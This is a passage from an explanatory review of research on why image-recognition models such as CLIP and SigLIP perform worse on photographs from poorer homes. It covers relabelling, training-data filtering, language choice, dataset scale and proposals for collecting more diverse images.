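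In the relabelling, an average of 38.25% of photographs across topics had an object name that didn't match the topic. But LLaVA and GPT-4 produced the names and GPT-4o judged the matches, so a wrong caption would count as a wrong label. Gustafson and colleagues' human annotators rejected about half that share, 18.1%. The true share could be closer to their figure, though the two studies covered different sets of images and asked different questions.

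Function labels partly address the objection. A straw mat is arguably not a bed, but it provides a place to sleep, so a low score for that description is the model's error. Since the checkers accepted 90% of the function labels and CLIP's scores still rose with income, mismatched names probably don't explain the whole gap. They also don't easily explain CLIP's very low recall for shoes in poor homes, because there is seldom any doubt that "shoes" is the right name.

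Scoring the Malawian photograph against "straw mat" would be a more direct test. If CLIP did as well on correctly named objects from poor homes as on those from rich ones, the labels would be the cause of the performance gap. The researchers have the object names for this comparison, but they don't report it in the paper.

### Gains for poorer homes and losses for richer ones

The gap can narrow because models do better on images from poorer homes, worse on images from richer homes, or both. Translation narrowed the gap between higher-income and lower-income images by about 4 points on average across 40 languages, but it lowered recall in all four quartiles.

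Function labels narrowed CLIP's recall gap between higher- and lower-income images by 6 points, but overall recall fell. Since the two groups are about the same size, the overall change is roughly the average of their two changes. For that average to be negative, recall must have risen by less than 3 points for lower-income images, if it rose at all, and fallen by more than 3 for higher-income ones. More than half of the narrowing therefore comes from losses on higher-income images. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the overall fall, but if it was more than 3 points, recall fell for lower-income images too. These limits are approximate because the 6 points are a median over topics, not an average over images.

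Suffixes naming low-income countries have a worse tradeoff, raising scores on lower-income images by about 2 points on average and lowering scores on higher-income images by more than 21. The combined prompts seem to offer the best tradeoff of the Michigan team's methods, with clear gains for lower-income images and only small losses for higher-income ones.

How much the losses matter depends on how the prompts are used. A search engine that added "from Burundi" to every query would serve most of its users badly. But someone assembling a dataset could run the default prompt and several suffix prompts, pool the results and have people remove the mistakes. Nwatu and colleagues recommend their suffixes for this kind of dataset balancing and advise against using them to favour one group in services for the general public. They also point out that no prompt can retrieve photographs that aren't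 in the collection.

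## Training data and the question of whom AI serves

Developers who build training sets from the web often use CLIP to discard pictures whose text doesn't seem to fit. If CLIP scores pictures from poorer homes too low, fewer of them are used to train the next model. That model then learns even less about such homes, and may itself be used as a filter. Nwatu's warning about screening software, in the University of Michigan's news release, points to this feedback loop.

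### CLIP as a filter

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe building a public dataset of 413 million image-text pairs. They collected images from web pages together with their alt-text, the description that a page's author can attach to an image. After removing duplicates, tiny images and very short texts, they used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and discarded every pair that scored below 0.30.

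With both of the OpenAI encoders that Nwatu and colleagues tested, the average Dollar Street photograph scores below 0.30 in every income quartile, so the effect of a 0.30 cut-off depends on the share of each quartile that scores above it. If the scores again follow bell curves with an invented standard deviation of 0.025, then with ViT-B/32 about 0.4% of photographs from poor homes would pass, compared with 3.9% of those from rich homes, a tenfold difference. With a cut-off of 0.25, the shares would be about 25% and 60%. A strict filter can therefore turn a small difference in average scores into a very large relative difference in the share of photographs that pass.

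The Michigan team compared each picture with its Dollar Street topic, but LAION's creators filtered their data by comparing pictures with the captions that web page authors had written. A clay pot that scores badly as a "refrigerator" might pass easily with the caption "clay pot for cooling water". But a caption in Swahili will probably score low whatever the picture shows, because CLIP learned mostly from English. So we can't tell from the Dollar Street scores how many pictures of poor homes a filter removes.

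A more direct test is to run the filter on web data and see what it removes. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) did this in *Who's in and who's out?* with CommonPool, a large collection of web images and texts. CLIP was more likely to exclude data relating to non-Western regions or LGBTQ+ identity. Web images come without income figures, so the result supports the first half of the loop for regions but not directly for poor households.

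The second half is whether the next model gets worse. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Xiao Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained same-sized models on three sets of 5 billion pairs. One was a sample of English pairs with no quality filter, one contained English pairs that CLIP had selected, and one came from another filter that the team had trained on multilingual web data. These are the accuracies in per cent at the end of training:

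| Test | No quality filter | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Dollar Street, up to $200 a month | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street, $200 to $685 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Dollar Street, $685 to $1,998 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Dollar Street, over $1,998 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Naming a Dollar Street photograph's country | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

CLIP filtering raised accuracy slightly on ImageNet but lowered it on Dollar Street at every income level. Accuracy fell least for the poorest homes, by 0.8 points compared with 3.4 for the richest, so the income gap narrowed. The loss for the poorest homes is uncertain, because the CLIP-filtered model did better on them at two of the five points where the team measured accuracy during training. Perhaps an English-only sample has so few pictures of such homes that the filter has little to remove.

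The other filter raised accuracy at all four income levels, so filtering doesn't have to harm recognition. But it made the model much worse at telling countries apart. The experiment supports the worry that CLIP filtering removes cultural variety, but not the fear that the poorest homes lose the most from it.

### English-only data and bigger data

Filtering by language had a clearer effect on results for poorer homes. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, trained three SigLIP models on each of three versions of one web dataset. Each model saw 10 billion image-text pairs. The first version kept only pairs with English text, as many developers do. The second kept pairs in all languages, and the third was the second with all its text machine-translated into English.

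The English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from homes with incomes of up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With translated global data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Overall accuracy on Dollar Street rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.4% to 68.2%. Some of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy for the richest group, since accuracy fell for photographs from North America and Europe.

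Translating the global data into English mattered, since models trained on the untranslated data reached 48.8% on Dollar Street, barely more than the English-only ones. The test's labels are in English, which favors a model trained on pictures from around the world paired with English text.

Pouget and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid the loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They trained a model on translated global data and switched to English-only data for the last sixth of the training. It matched the English-only models on ImageNet and was still better at naming landmarks around the world, with 45.9% accuracy against 43.8%. Without the switch, landmark accuracy was 49.5%, so switching removed more than half of the gain. Results for household objects from poor homes might differ from those for landmarks.

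Adding more data of the same kind helped poorer homes less. Wang and colleagues compared datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs in all languages, without translation or quality filters. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with the smallest dataset went through it a hundred times. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard Western benchmarks (p = 0.9) but a clear difference on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

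Much of that second gain was in guessing where a photograph was taken, which is a different task from recognising the objects in it. The largest model's accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, while its accuracy at naming the object rose only from 51.4% to 52.7%.

The paper's fairness section concludes that training on 100 billion pairs reduces disparities in performance, but for income this is true only of the smallest model. Its accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 32.5 points with 1 billion pairs to 29.0 with 100 billion. The middle-sized model's gap grew slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4 points, and the largest model's stayed at about 32. The largest model's accuracy on the poorest homes rose from 32.3% to 34.1% with a hundred times as many distinct pairs.

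### Newer models

Google DeepMind addressed some of these concerns in its next public encoder, *SigLIP 2*. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) drew 90% of their training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, and filtered the data to reduce social biases. The Michigan team still found an income gap when it tested the model on function labels.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, September 2026) suggests that general improvements won't close the gap by themselves. Mahbub and Biswas scored 27 image classifiers trained on ImageNet by how much more alike each model's outputs are for two pictures of the same class than for two of different classes. The score uses only ordinary ImageNet pictures, yet it predicted very well which models would do best on Dollar Street (a rank correlation of 0.94).

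Models with higher scores also had larger gaps in accuracy between high-income and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.75), but the relative gap didn't change significantly. In a hypothetical case where accuracy rises from 20% to 30% for poor homes and from 40% to 60% for rich ones, the gap grows from 20 points to 30, but accuracy for poor homes is still half that for rich ones. Whether that is progress depends on whether one cares more about accuracy for poor homes or about the gap in points.

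These are classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and the test used only 1,600 Dollar Street images. Neither they nor the encoders are chat models. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use an encoder like SigLIP, so they could inherit its weaknesses. The attached language model might compensate for some of them, for example by using the rest of a kitchen to identify a ring of stones as a stove. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended extending their own analysis to such systems.

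### Collecting the missing pictures

According to Nwatu and colleagues, web scraping misses the 37% of the world's population whose homes have little or no internet access. Someone has to photograph those homes, and fair pay for crowdsourced photographs is about $1.08 per image, not counting the researchers' time. In *Annotations on a Budget* (2024), Ignat, Bai, Nwatu and Mihalcea looked for where that money would do the most good.

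The team combined Dollar Street with GeoDE and kept 1,501 combinations of topic and country, such as toothbrushes in Rwanda, with at least ten images each. For each combination, they averaged the image vectors and compared the result with the average for web images of the same topic. Most of the web images came from ImageNet, and about 200 per topic came from LAION. The researchers did this with three models, CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2. In 422 combinations, similarity was below average with all three models.

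Photographs from the United States resembled the web images on nearly every topic; the exceptions were medicine, spices, ceilings, clothes and makeup. For toothbrushes, photographs from the Netherlands, the United States and Brazil were close to the web images, while those from Malawi, Rwanda and Myanmar were far from them. This fits the view that training data are mostly Western, though it is better evidence about ImageNet than about LAION. The total of 422 below-average combinations of topic and country means little by itself, because some must fall below average however diverse the web images are. The list of combinations is more useful for choosing which images to collect.

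The list also has large holes. Another 3,329 combinations had fewer than ten images, too few to assess.

Pictures from one country can sometimes replace those from another, but distance is a poor predictor of which countries' pictures are similar. The correlation between visual similarity and the distance between capitals was −0.01. Tunisian pictures looked more like Bolivian ones (a similarity of 0.94) than Austrian ones (0.80), although Bolivia is seven times as far away. The researchers suggest that income, climate or history may matter more. Argentina's pictures had the highest average similarity to those of other countries, so they might be widely useful. Burundi's had the lowest, so pictures from elsewhere probably can't replace them.

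The team trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors. It reached 91.1% accuracy with all the training photographs from the target country. When the team replaced some of these, photographs from similar-looking countries worked better than those from dissimilar countries or the web. When half or more of the original photographs were removed, adding ones from dissimilar countries or the web could be worse than adding none.

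The similarity measure covers the whole picture, including the background, so a toothbrush on a piece of wood counts as different from the same kind of toothbrush in a bathroom container. Some of the 422 combinations may therefore involve familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

### The six recommendations

Data collection is one of six things that Nwatu and colleagues asked for in 2023:

1. Study how large the gap is, since researchers have paid too little attention to poor households.
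2. Report a model's results by location and income instead of relying on one average.
3. Match the diversity of the data to the model's purpose, with the highest standard for models that many other systems will build on.
4. Document the training data and any known biases.
5. Invest in geographically diverse datasets, partly through crowdsourcing.
6. Use more flexible labels, and involve people from the places shown in choosing them.

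*No Filter* strongly supports the second. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen English-only data without noticing that it lowered accuracy on images from poorer homes. But the Michigan team's suggestion to infer income from location is risky. Accuracy rose with income even within India, so a company that tested only by location could miss much of the gap.

Companies have done little about the fourth. OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, and Google DeepMind kept its 100 billion image-text pairs and their metadata private, citing standard industry policy.

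The sixth came partly from the experience of GeoDE's creators, who at first received too few photographs of stoves because contributors didn't always think of their own cooking appliance as a "stove". The number rose only after the researchers clarified what they meant. The Michigan team later tried function labels, which are one way to address this problem.

### Who builds AI, and for whom

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (2024), Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues argue that the problem runs through the whole industry, including its incentives and workforce. Psychologists coined "WEIRD" in 2010 for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations their field mostly studied. The ten authors, who draw on experience of twelve cultures, think a similarly narrow group develops AI and benefits from it.

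The authors argue that companies build for rich countries and major languages because they expect less profit from small or poor groups. They imagine a founder in Romania who must choose between customers in Western Europe and the United States and a home market that she understands better but that may pay less. They also suspect that companies underestimate what smaller markets are worth.

Governments and charities could fill the gap, but the authors see obstacles too. A country that spends money on underserved groups may fall behind rivals that spend it on competitiveness. Charities have to weigh AI against other needs, such as immediate aid. The authors want public and charitable money for less profitable areas, incentives for companies to balance fairness with profit, and research projects in which local communities are equal partners from the start.

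The makeup of the workforce matters because people's backgrounds affect the labels they give. The paper cites a 2018 study that found 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were in the United States and 16% were in India.

This position paper doesn't test experimentally whether a more diverse workforce produces models that perform more evenly. The evidence from Google DeepMind supports the paper's point about incentives, because a company that competes on ImageNet scores has a reason to keep its data English-only. But it also partly counts against the paper's argument, because a team at a large Western company narrowed the income gap by changing the data.

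### From recognition to inequality

In the news release, Mihalcea said that AI tools fail to reflect a large part of the population, mainly people on the lowest incomes. "This can quickly lead to even larger inequality gaps," she said. Ignat added that neglecting demographic factors could worsen discrimination and poverty. The 2023 paper warns that if researchers neglect the problem, AI will "exponentially increase" the digital divide.

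The experiments show that CLIP and similar models recognise and retrieve household photographs less well when the home is poorer. They don't measure whether this widens inequality. It would do so only if products that matter to people relied on these models, the errors carried over into those products, and poor households lost income or services as a result. Each step is plausible, but nothing in the data shows that inequality would grow "exponentially".

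The WEIRD paper illustrates how the harm might happen with an invented businesswoman, Chinasa, who sells African bath sponges online. Wondering why sales are slow, she searches for "sponge" and finds one picture like hers among a hundred results. The Michigan team measured this kind of retrieval failure, which could cost a real seller money. Other failures would do little harm; for example, someone shopping for a refrigerator loses nothing if clay pots rank low.

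### Guessing income from a photograph

Better recognition of poor homes also carries a risk. Dollar Street pairs photographs with incomes, so anyone could use it to train a model that guesses a household's income from a picture. Other researchers have already used Google Street View to identify low-income neighbourhoods in the United States. Nwatu and colleagues warn about such uses in their ethics statement. They add that vision-language models could indirectly identify which pictures come from lower-income homes, and oppose using AI for tasks that lead to discrimination.

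CLIP's alignment score alone would be a poor tool for this because it is only moderately linked to income. A model trained on the full image vectors would probably do much better. Pouget and colleagues used such vectors to predict location. With up to 25 example photographs per country, a simple classifier identified the right country for 24.4% of Dollar Street photographs using the English-only encoder, and for 29.2% using the one trained on translated global data.

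They propose this ability as a measure of cultural diversity. A lender with photographs of applicants' homes could use a similar classifier, trained on incomes, to turn poorer people away.
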